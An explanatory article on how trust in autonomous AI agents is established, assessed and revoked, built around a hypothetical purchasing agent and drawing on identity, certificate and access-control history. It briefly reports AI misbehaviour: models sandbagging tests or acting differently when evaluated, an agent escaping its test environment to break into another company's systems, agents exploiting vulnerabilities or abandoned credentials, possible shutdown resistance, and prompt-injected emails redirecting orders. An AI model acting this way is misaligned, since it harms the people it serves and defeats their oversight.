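# Trust management for autonomous AI agents: how trust is established, assessed, maintained and revoked

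## What it means to trust an AI agent, and the stages of managing that trust

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. It can run commands, send messages, spend money and pass work to other agents without a person approving every step. Trust management is the set of methods by which people and organisations decide what such a system may do, check whether it still deserves that authority, and withdraw that authority when it does not. Computer scientists have used the term since the 1990s for rules that let a program accept or refuse a request based on the credentials that come with it. Agents make the problem harder because no one specifies all their actions in advance.

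### A purchasing agent

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer hands its routine buying to an AI agent. The agent reads suppliers' emails, compares their prices and delivery dates, and places orders of up to $5,000. The purchasing manager skims a list of the orders once a week.

This system makes decisions and acts "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals", so it fits the definition of an AI agent in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A chatbot that recommended a supplier and left the order to the manager would not fit.

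The manufacturer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A *relying party* is whoever must decide whether to accept the agent's request or its work. In NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, the term covers an entity that relies on an assertion about a natural person's identity, typically to process a transaction or grant access. The term needs a broader meaning for agents. The supplier's ordering system is a relying party when it receives an order, and so is the purchasing manager who lets the order through without reading it.

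*Delegation* means passing some of one's authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes this from dividing a job into parts, because delegation also assigns responsibility and so affects who is accountable for the outcome. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the limits on this authority must exist independently of the agent's behaviour and hold at every handover. If the purchasing agent may spend $5,000, it cannot authorise another agent to spend $6,000 on shipping.

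A *credential* is a digital token or certificate that proves an identity or a permission. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice owns a trading agent and issues it a credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically. A separate record of her ownership marks her as the person accountable for the agent. The manufacturer's agent could carry a similar credential that lets it buy only bicycle parts, for up to $5,000 an order, until 31 March.

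### Trust, trustworthiness and authority

In ordinary speech, people conflate trust, trustworthiness and authority. Trust is a relying party's willingness to depend on the agent without checking everything it does. Trustworthiness is how far the agent deserves that trust for a given task and setting. Authority is both what the agent is permitted to do and what it is technically able to do, and it may well be able to do more than it is permitted to.

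What an agent can do, how much people trust it and how reliable it is can change independently. Suppose a manufacturer's agent connects to catalogue software that gains a payment function overnight. The agent can now send money, although the manufacturer's staff trust it no more than before and it is no better at judging invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this tool-set drift and recommends fresh approval, or a narrower permission, whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's description changes or the agent delegates to a sub-agent.

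Or the vendor replaces the language model with a new version that misreads delivery terms in German. The agent is now less trustworthy, but the limit is still $5,000 and the manager still skims the list on Fridays. This is probably the most dangerous case, because nothing the manager normally looks at has changed.

Trust can also change while the agent and its credential stay the same. For example, the manager reads about a fraud at another company and starts checking every order, so the company now pays for the hours of checking as well as for the agent.

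### Trust as accepted vulnerability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other party to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which for the manufacturer might be money or a week's production.

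In their model, trust depends on three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. People also differ in how readily they trust others, which matters most before they have any evidence about the other party.

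Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to rely on another party from actually doing so. Trust becomes risky only when someone acts on it, for example by giving the other party control of an important account. They proposed that people compare their trust with the perceived risk of the particular act, and go ahead if the trust is greater. The question "Do you trust them?", they wrote, needs the qualifier "trust them to do what?" A manager can let the agent reorder brake cables for $80 but refuse it a $40,000 contract for frames, without having changed their opinion of the agent.

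People seem to treat AI agents in much this way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use an open-source agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. Average trust on a five-point scale was between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline in a folder, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, but only 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.85 or less for the other tasks. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good, but all 20 were bothered that the agent sent it without a confirmation step. One student who had told the agent to send it still thought it should have stopped for a review. In the terms of the 1995 model, the agent did tolerably on ability and badly on integrity. However,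 the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the agent's work.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers asked how much trust is the right amount. Lee and See set out the vocabulary still in use in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do.

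The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its navigation system. They did not intervene when the system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit.

Lee and See also asked how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability (*resolution*) and whether it is tied to particular functions and moments (*specificity*). Both matter a good deal for agents that do many kinds of work. A manager with one overall level of confidence in the purchasing agent may be right on average but wrong about every task, trusting it too much with contract terms and too little with brake cables.

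### What fits a machine, and what people dispute

Ability carries over easily, since a company can test an agent and record its results. Lee and See matched integrity to automation's *process*, meaning how the system works and whether its method suits the situation, and benevolence to its *purpose*, meaning why its designers built it. The analogy is weaker for purpose because automation, they argued, has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. On that view, asking whether the purchasing agent is benevolent means asking about its vendor, including whether the vendor takes a commission from certain suppliers.

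The description was written for the machinery of 2004 and applies less well to an agent that plans its own steps. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, but they also cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when being evaluated. Integrity is easier to handle than benevolence because a company can observe whether an agent keeps to its limits without deciding whether it has principles.

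The 1995 definition applies only to a party that the trusting side perceives "to act and react with volition". Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a farmer, who takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Because the definition depends on perception, someone who sees an AI agent as acting deliberately can trust it in the full sense, whatever happens inside it. Researchers still measure the three qualities as perceptions. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) used questionnaire statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind." Answers to such statements show how people perceive an assistant, but they are weak evidence of what it will do.

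In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that trust in an AI agent lacks a basis that trust in an employee has. Employers trust employees partly because employees know, before they act, that institutions can damage their future. An agent has no career or standing to lose, and when it errs, the people who deployed it bear the consequences. Engineers may retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but this corrects the problem without deterring the agent when it acts. DeBardeleben therefore defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk.

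This conflicts with the older account more than it may appear to. Mayer and colleagues treat controls as a substitute for trust, because controls reduce vulnerability. Strong controls can even stop trust from developing, because good conduct then looks like a response to the controls. DeBardeleben treats the spending cap as part of what makes it reasonable to trust the agent. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice, because the record of an agent that cannot place an order above $500 provides little evidence of what it would do with $5,000.

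Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to give agents something to lose, since a damaged record would reduce an agent's future earnings. DeBardeleben grants that future systems might become sensitive to consequences, but replies that most current ones have no lasting preferences about their own future. Giving them a strong drive for self-preservation, DeBardeleben adds, could lead them to resist shutdown or conceal defects. DeBardeleben's argument is more convincing for today's agents, because their earnings go to the operator. Reputation is still useful for these agents, since the risk of lost earnings gives the operator a reason to fix or replace them.

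### The five stages

Existing "lifecycle" descriptions tend to track either an agent's authority or the trust placed in it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces a credential through provisioning, registration, rotation (regular replacement) and revocation. PosoMAS's *The Trust Lifecycle*, written for software made of many interacting agents, describes how two parties agree on an expected result, compare it with the actual one, and turn the experience into a value that guides their next interaction. A company needs to connect the two, so that what it learns about an agent changes what the agent is allowed to do.

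| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish | Whether the agent may buy anything, and within what limits | The purchasing manager and security staff; each supplier decides separately whether to take its orders | Who built and runs the agent, which tools it reaches, test results, who answers for its mistakes |
| Assess | Whether the agent deserves the reliance it now gets | The manager, or an auditor outside the team that runs it | Orders set against instructions, errors, actions outside the task |
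| Maintain | Whether the present limits still fit | The agent's named owner | Changes to the model, tools, suppliers or task; expiry dates of credentials |
| Reduce or revoke | Whether to narrow, pause or withdraw authority | A designated person, or an automatic rule that the company set beforehand | What went wrong, what the agent can still do, which other agents hold permissions from it |
| Restore | Whether to give authority back, and how much | Preferably someone other than the person who needs the agent working again | The cause of the failure, proof of the repair, results on small tasks since |

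Security practice favours least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its job requires. This is hard to apply when first establishing trust in an AI agent, because nobody can fully predict which actions the agent's job will require. Booth and colleagues list this difficulty as an open question.

An assessment of an agent depends on whether the assessor monitors its outcomes or its process, a distinction Tomašev and colleagues make. A check on outcomes would show the manufacturer that its parts arrived on time at a good price, but not whether the agent got that price by showing one supplier another's confidential quote.

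Proposals differ on how quickly to withdraw an agent's authority. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) defines six states (learning, trusted, monitored, restricted, revoked, deregistered) and forbids moving an agent directly from trusted to revoked. Minimum waiting times give operators time to assess the problem. Tomašev and colleagues favour automatic circuit breakers that immediately cancel an agent's active tokens along the whole delegation chain when its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. Waiting guards against false alarms and suits an agent whose price comparisons are slowly getting worse, but it works very badly when a fraudster controls the agent, because the company may never recover the money spent on each further order.

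Restoring authority is a decision of its own, because issuing a new credential takes moments and does nothing about whatever caused the failure.

### Three relations

The information in the table is not equally available to everyone. The purchasing manager knows what the company wanted, can question the agent and can look back over months of orders, but has limited attention to give to this. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, use the example of a small software fix to show how much human review changes what matters. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and suits the surrounding code. If the agent installs the same fix without review, the severity of a possible failure matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks in use.

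A service such as the supplier's ordering system receives an order and a credential, but typically has access to neither the manager's instructions nor the agent's past work. The supplier mostly needs to know whether the manufacturer authorised the order and will pay. It therefore relies largely on trust in the principal and in whoever issued the credential, which makes identity and certificates important. This case is also less settled. The NIST project proposed by Booth and colleagues starts with agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, and the purchasing agent may be one of those external agents from the supplier's point of view.

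Agents may also depend on other agents. If the purchasing agent asks another agent to rank suppliers, any mistake in the ranking feeds into the order, and the manager who approves the order relies on a ranking they never read. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. Trust in the result then depends on how well each agent monitors. "Trust" between agents need not imply any attitude. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures it as how much less an agent checks a partner that has a good record, when checking uses resources. Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, and they would have classed reduced checking as the latter. With software, though, it is hard to see what else one could measure.

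### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these questions comes from specifications, mathematical models, experiments, tests, records of use, incident reports and surveys, which support different kinds of conclusions. A specification states how a system should behave. Readers can check it for gaps, but even a sound rule for cancelling credentials doesn't show whether any company follows it. An experiment can identify a cause if its design separates the possible causes. Pochampally and colleagues point out that theirs does not, because the email was both irreversible and visible to another person, and either could explain the loss of trust. An incident report can establish that something happens outside a planned study. DeBardeleben recounts how, in July 2026, an agent being tested at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over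 roughly 17,600 actions. This shows that such containment can fail but doesn't establish how often it does.

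## How trust in people and network services is managed, and what carries over to agents

Companies have long managed trust in staff and in software, and they tend to treat a new AI agent as one or the other. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper from the software vendor WSO2, Kalyanasundaram describes three ways they do this: giving the agent a human user's account, an account shared by several programs, or the identity of a stateless workload (a program that remembers nothing between requests).

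Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical case of a shared account going wrong. A team in a hurry gives a procurement assistant an existing software account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data. The account's permissions technically allowed all of this without any break-in, and no named person was responsible for the agent.

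### Employees and licensed professionals

An employer first establishes that an applicant is who they claim to be, which NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) call identity proofing. The employer works out which unique person the applicant claims to be, checks that the supporting documents are genuine, and confirms that the applicant is that person, for example by comparing their face with a passport photograph.

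Identity proofing doesn't test honesty or skill. Probation helps assess both, because the employer watches the new hire do real work while dismissal is still easy. In most of the US federal civil service, probation lasts a year. Employees used to stay on afterward if the agency did nothing. Since an executive order of April 2025, the job ends when probation does unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. Authority granted by an expiring credential similarly lapses unless someone renews it.

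Employers then attach permissions to jobs, as Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) proposes. A purchasing clerk can place orders, a payments officer can release money, and a rule can stop one person from holding both roles, so that fraud needs two people. When someone changes jobs, the company should replace the old role with the new one. In practice, managers request the new access and forget about the old, so long-serving staff accumulate permissions. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, therefore calls for organisations to review access at every transfer. It also calls for them to disable leavers' access within a set time and collect their badges, keys and devices.

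When a US state medical board withdraws a doctor's licence, hospitals in other states need to find out. To help them, the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990, collects records of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to join the staff and every two years afterwards, so a hospital that does only the minimum could miss a withdrawal in another state for many months. Hospitals can also subscribe to continuous alerts. Network engineers faced the same problem with revoked certificates.

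Legal liability is supposed to prevent harm by making people careful. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why this can fail when people own less than the harm they might cause. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. It is worth taking because it saves $10,000 on average. But someone who owns only $100,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves them only $1,000 on average and they skip it. An AI agent owns nothing, so liability gives it no financial reason to take precautions.

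The law usually makes someone with assets responsible, as when an employer pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal took much the same approach to software. It held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

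Most of the administrative part of this system suits agents well. A company can give an agent a role, a named manager and a leaving date. It can also remove an agent's access more completely than a former employee's, because the employee may remember passwords, although copies of the agent's credentials may survive in files and logs. Probation carries over only partly. An agent can process a year's worth of orders in a test environment in an afternoon, but the results are informative only if the real orders are similar.

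### Certificates and the authorities that issue them

When the purchasing agent connects to the supplier's ordering site, it needs to use the site's web certificate to check that it has reached the supplier and not an impostor.

1. The supplier generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to a *certificate authority*, an organisation that vouches for websites.
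2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, usually by asking it to place a random value on the website or in the domain's public records.
3. The authority signs a certificate that contains the name, the public key, a serial number and an expiry date.
4. On each connection, the site presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The browser or other client follows the signatures up to a root authority on a list that its vendor maintains.

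A certificate shows only that whoever holds the key controlled the domain name when the certificate authority checked, so a fraudster with a plausible domain name can get one too.

If a thief copies the private key, the authority must tell everyone to stop accepting the certificate. Authorities first published revocation lists, which are signed lists of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. The lists grew long and went out of date between issues. In 1999 engineers added the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which lets a browser ask the authority about a single certificate. Most browsers connected anyway when no answer came, because otherwise an outage at the authority would take thousands of sites offline. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks in 2012 to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block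 the status check as well.

The online check also let the authority see which sites people at a given IP address were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, closed its online checking service in August 2025, mainly because of this privacy risk. Earlier that year the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month. Chrome and Firefox now rely largely on compressed revocation data that their vendors send out in advance.

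Another solution is to issue certificates that expire quickly, so that revocation matters less. If a thief takes a key at a random moment, the certificate has on average half its life left, which is 100 days for a 200-day certificate and three days for a six-day one. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser vendors set common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days. Shorter lives make services more dependent on the issuer, because a long outage there eventually stops every service that cannot renew. A fifteen-minute credential is an obvious choice for an agent whose task takes ten minutes.

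### When the authority itself loses trust

Browser vendors can also withdraw trust from an authority, which invalidates everything it has signed. The largest case was Symantec's. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by Symantec's Thawte brand. Google found it through Certificate Transparency, the public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Symantec said employees had created it during testing, dismissed those responsible and counted 23 such test certificates. Further searches found 164 more, for 76 domains, and another 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

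In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates. That March, Google's Chrome team wrote that an inquiry into 127 certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, and that Symantec had let outside companies issue certificates without proper oversight. Symantec called this exaggerated, saying that 127 certificates were improper and that no consumer had been harmed.

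Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec on an announced schedule, because the company had accounted for more than 30% of valid web certificates by volume in early 2015, too many to reject at once. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it rejected the rest of those from the old infrastructure. By then the process had taken three years, and Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

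Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, within days of the discovery in 2011 that an intruder had used its systems to create a false certificate for Google. Someone was using the certificate to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt the next month. The difference in treatment makes sense, because the attack was under way and few sites depended on the company. It also suggests that an authority can become too widely used to remove quickly, and the same could happen to a popular model vendor or issuer of agent credentials. Chrome handled the authority Entrust more smoothly in 2024, rejecting only certificates first logged after a date in November so that existing ones kept working until they expired.

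### Credentials that justify an action

A certificate shows whose key signed an order, but the supplier still needs a separate record of what that party may do. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) proposed attaching permissions directly to keys, without first looking up the key holder's name, and coined the term "trust management" for this approach. Its program, PolicyMaker, takes a proposed action, the keys that signed the request, the relying party's own policy and any supporting credentials. It checks whether the credentials justify the action under the policy, and considers the requester's identity only if the policy requires it.

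PolicyMaker let people write the conditions as small programs. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss proved in 1998 that, with this much flexibility, no algorithm can always decide whether an arbitrary set of such credentials justifies a request. They also found a restricted class that a computer can check efficiently. One of the restrictions is *monotonicity*, meaning an extra credential can never turn an approval into a refusal.

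KeyNote, the successor that Blaze and colleagues published in 1999, is monotonic and uses a simple fixed language. In slightly simplified form, the manufacturer could give its purchasing agent this credential:

```
Authorizer: "manufacturer-key"
Licensees:  "agent-key"
Conditions: category == "bicycle parts"
            && @amount <= 5000
            && date <= "20270331";
Signature:  (made with the manufacturer's private key)
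```

Suppose the supplier's policy accepts orders from the manufacturer's key up to $20,000. When the agent signs an order for $3,200, KeyNote finds a chain from the policy through the manufacturer to the agent and checks that the order meets the conditions at every link. The agent's limit is therefore the smaller of $20,000 and $5,000. If the agent licenses a shipping agent to spend $6,000, the supplier's software still refuses anything above $5,000. For larger orders, the manufacturer could require both signatures by writing a second credential whose licensees are `"agent-key" && "manager-key"`.

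This approach is nearly thirty years old and very close to what delegation to agents needs, but it has two weaknesses. First, because KeyNote is monotonic, nobody can cancel a credential by issuing another one. Revocation has to come from expiry dates or from outside KeyNote, and it gets harder when agents have passed permissions on to other agents. Second, the software checks only the attributes that the conditions mention. If a fraudulent email persuades the agent to order $4,900 of brake cables that nobody needs, the order still passes because its category, amount and date meet the conditions.

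### Zero trust and access that ends mid-session

Companies used to trust whatever was inside their own network. Under *zero trust*, coming from inside the network no longer makes a request more trusted. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) describes the usual design. An enforcement point between the requester and the resource passes each request to a decision point, which considers the requester's identity, the state of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, recent behaviour and reports of current threats. If the decision point approves the request, the enforcement point opens access to that resource for that session, with the least privilege the task needs. The purchasing agent might get access to the table of open orders and nothing else in the database.

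The same document briefly discusses software agents that help run networks. It warns that an attacker might induce such an agent to do something the attacker has no right to do, and that an agent may face a weaker identity check than a person, such as a single API key (a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests). NIST wrote this in 2020, before language-model agents were common. Its current project on agent identity will apply both SP 800-207 and the identity guidelines, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

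A decision to grant access at the start of a session can go out of date. Most services accept an access token until it expires, commonly after about an hour, because they check its signature without contacting the issuer. *Continuous access evaluation* lets the issuer tell services about changes before then. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets security rules. After receiving one, the service can refuse the client's next request and send it back to the issuer for a new decision. Microsoft's version lets tokens last up to 28 hours because services can reject them early, but Microsoft warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to have effect.

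A fifteen-minute delay in revoking access is tolerable for a dismissed employee, but in that time a malfunctioning agent that places a $5,000 order every ten seconds would spend $450,000 on 90 orders without exceeding its limit per order. The agent also needs a limit on total spending, enforced at the point of purchase.

The standard events also concern accounts and devices, and an agent can go wrong when there is no problem with either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, point out that a sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Ending the purchasing agent's session would not cancel an order already waiting in the supplier's system.

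### Identity standards for agents

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* finds that early users of agents are repeating familiar mistakes. People hand agents their own passwords. Developers give agents API keys that never expire and leave the keys in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. Agents that run on a laptop often get all of the owner's access, so no one can tell from the records whether the agent or the owner did something.

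The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Much of the technology for this already exists. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, gives a running program a short-lived identity document after checking where and how it runs. OAuth lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify details such as an amount and a payee, rather than only a broad category of access. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published OAuth and both extensions. The August post describes WIMSE, the IETF's work on identity for programs that run across several systems,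 as still emerging. Transaction Tokens, which would carry a request's permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them at each step, are also still in development.

OAuth can also name both an agent and its principal. The IETF's token exchange standard (RFC 8693, 2020) distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent looks exactly like the user, from delegation, in which the token names the user as its subject and the agent as the *actor*. With delegation, the supplier could see that the purchasing agent placed the order on the manager's behalf. If a sub-agent takes over, the token can also list the earlier actors. That list is useful to investigators, but the standard requires services to base their decision only on the subject and the current actor.

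*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) argues that existing standards leave a bigger gap. OAuth identifies the registered application, but an agent is software inside that application and makes choices nobody listed at registration. If ten agents run in one application, the service's records may not show which of them acted, and cutting off the application stops all ten. Sharif proposes a signed "passport" for each running agent, with five levels of assurance, and a signature on every operation. The criticism is fair for many current deployments but less fair for the standards, which already let a company register agents separately or name them as actors.

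Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and reported that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. The proposal would add these features, so the figure shows how far practice is from the proposal, not how many of the servers were unsafe for their purpose.

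None of the work specific to agents is a finished standard. Sharif's document is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted. It is informational, defines no protocol and expires on 27 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, is developing KYA-OS, a framework that the vendor Vouched donated in March 2026. *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), a joint announcement by the foundation and the vendor, reports that merchants in early demonstrations could verify which agent was buying, for which person and with what permission. The lowest conformance level of KYA-OS uses existing identifiers, and the next adds delegation credentials and support for revocation.

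NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In August, a NIST blog post promised another on design principles, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as the second in the series. These posts are not binding. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments to decide the scope of its project, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

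At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, engineers were still discussing what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed in a joint session how loosely people had treated the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A service needs an identity for a single copy to stop one that has gone wrong, and an identity for the software to block every copy of a version with a known flaw. The meeting also included AUDIT, a session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents. It was a "birds of a feather" session, the IETF's format for discussing a topic that has no working group yet, so it produced no standard.

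### The privacy objection

Flanagan also questions how much identification is necessary. A service may need to know that someone authorised an agent to book a flight without needing to know who. Agents may expose more about people than web browsing does, because their instructions can include reasons and constraints. An airline that might otherwise see only that someone looked at flights could learn from an agent's request that the traveller has a medical condition, a fixed budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If many services see the same agent identifier, they can combine what they know, much as advertisers do with tracking cookies.

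The case for identifying agents is strongest when someone may later need to prove who authorised what. NIST mentions financial transactions and health records as examples. Flanagan accepts that liability is perhaps the best reason to identify agents, but thinks different purposes call for different information.

A partial compromise is for the issuer to know the principal while each service sees only a different pseudonym and the permission it needs. OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, supports separate identifiers for separate services. After a fraud, a court could order the issuer to name the principal. However, if every service asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns which services the agent uses. Let's Encrypt shut down its online checks because of this flaw. Credentials that expire within minutes largely remove the need for these checks, so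 they help with privacy as well as security. The purchasing agent needs little of this protection because its employer's name is on every order, but disclosure could do much more harm to someone using an agent to look for housing or medical care.

### People, services and agents compared

| | People | Network services | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the identity refers to | One person, for life | A name and a key that an operator controls | The operator, the software, its configuration or one running copy |
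| Predictability | Choose their own methods, within familiar habits | Follow paths fixed in code | Choose methods as they work, with less familiar habits |
| Deterrence | Career, licence, lawsuits | Falls on the operator | Falls on the operator |
| Copying | Impossible | Routine | Routine, and copies can include memory and instructions |
| Change by model update | No equivalent; people mostly change slowly | Sudden, usually in known functions | Sudden, possibly in any task |
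| Manipulation through inputs | Fraud and persuasion | Flaws that programmers can usually fix | Almost any text the agent reads; no complete fix |
| Speed of harm | Usually hours to months | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Correlated failure | Partial, through shared rules and incentives | Strong where services share software | Strong where agents share a model, and present across models |

Network services already share part of the identity problem that agents have. A certificate identifies whoever controls a domain, and they can replace all the software behind it without changing the certificate. This matters less for a service, because its customers mostly want to know which company is responsible. Customers using an agent may also care which model is making the decisions.

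Copying makes an agent's good record harder to interpret than a service's. Operators have always run many copies of a service, often under one key. With agents, though, an operator can make a thousand copies of one that has done well and give each a new task, with instructions the original never had. Sharif would require a distinct identity for every running copy, which helps investigators but leaves open how much of the original's record each copy deserves.

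Agents choose their methods more like people than like conventional software. Zhou and Zhang contrast them with conventional systems, in which programmers fix in code which component can call which. An agent plans as it goes, and two routes to the same goal may need different permissions. Managers give employees a budget and a job description without listing every step, partly because they know roughly what an employee would never consider. Few employees would exploit a vulnerability or use an abandoned credential to finish a task, but NIST warns that an agent may do so.

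Model updates have the weakest precedent in the table. Ordinary software can also change overnight, but its developers usually know which functions they have altered and can test those. A new model may behave differently on any task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model's behavior had changed but its abilities had not. Either change would have hurt a company that relied on the answers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) suggests tying an agent's identity to its current code and model, so that an update produces a new identity, which those relying on the agent can reassess. This would be useful for high-stakes agents, although it may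 be tedious if the vendor changes the model every few weeks.

Deterrence can apply to agents as it does to network services, through pressure on the people or organisations responsible for them. Browser vendors, for example, put pressure on Symantec, which had customers to lose. Pressure on an agent's operator works only if a relying party can find out who the operator is, which is a good reason to name the principal in the credential. It is less effective against an anonymous operator who can start again under a new name.

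People and network services can both be manipulated through the inputs they receive. Fraudsters trick employees with false invoices. Attackers also used to enter commands into web forms and have databases run them, until programmers largely solved the problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models process instructions and outside text together, with no equally reliable separation, so a supplier's email can contain a sentence that the agent treats as an order. This is called *prompt injection*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), argued that it may never be fixed as completely as the database problem was. Agents therefore hold credentials designed for software that could not be persuaded, although they are about as open to persuasion as people are.

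Agents, like other software, can do harm faster than people can intervene. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at the US firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Exchanges and brokers guard against such losses with automatic hard limits, and the same approach suits agents that spend money. It works less well for harms such as leaking a confidential email, which a spending cap can't limit.

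Large groups of people can fail together. Over five years, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees who had worked under the same sales targets and created accounts that customers had not asked for. Shared software fails more completely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Agents built on one model also share its weaknesses, and changing vendors may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

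This weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another. Suppose each agent misses 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. If they always missed the same invoices, the second agent would catch none that the first had missed, and 5% would still get through.

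## Trust scores calculated from past behaviour

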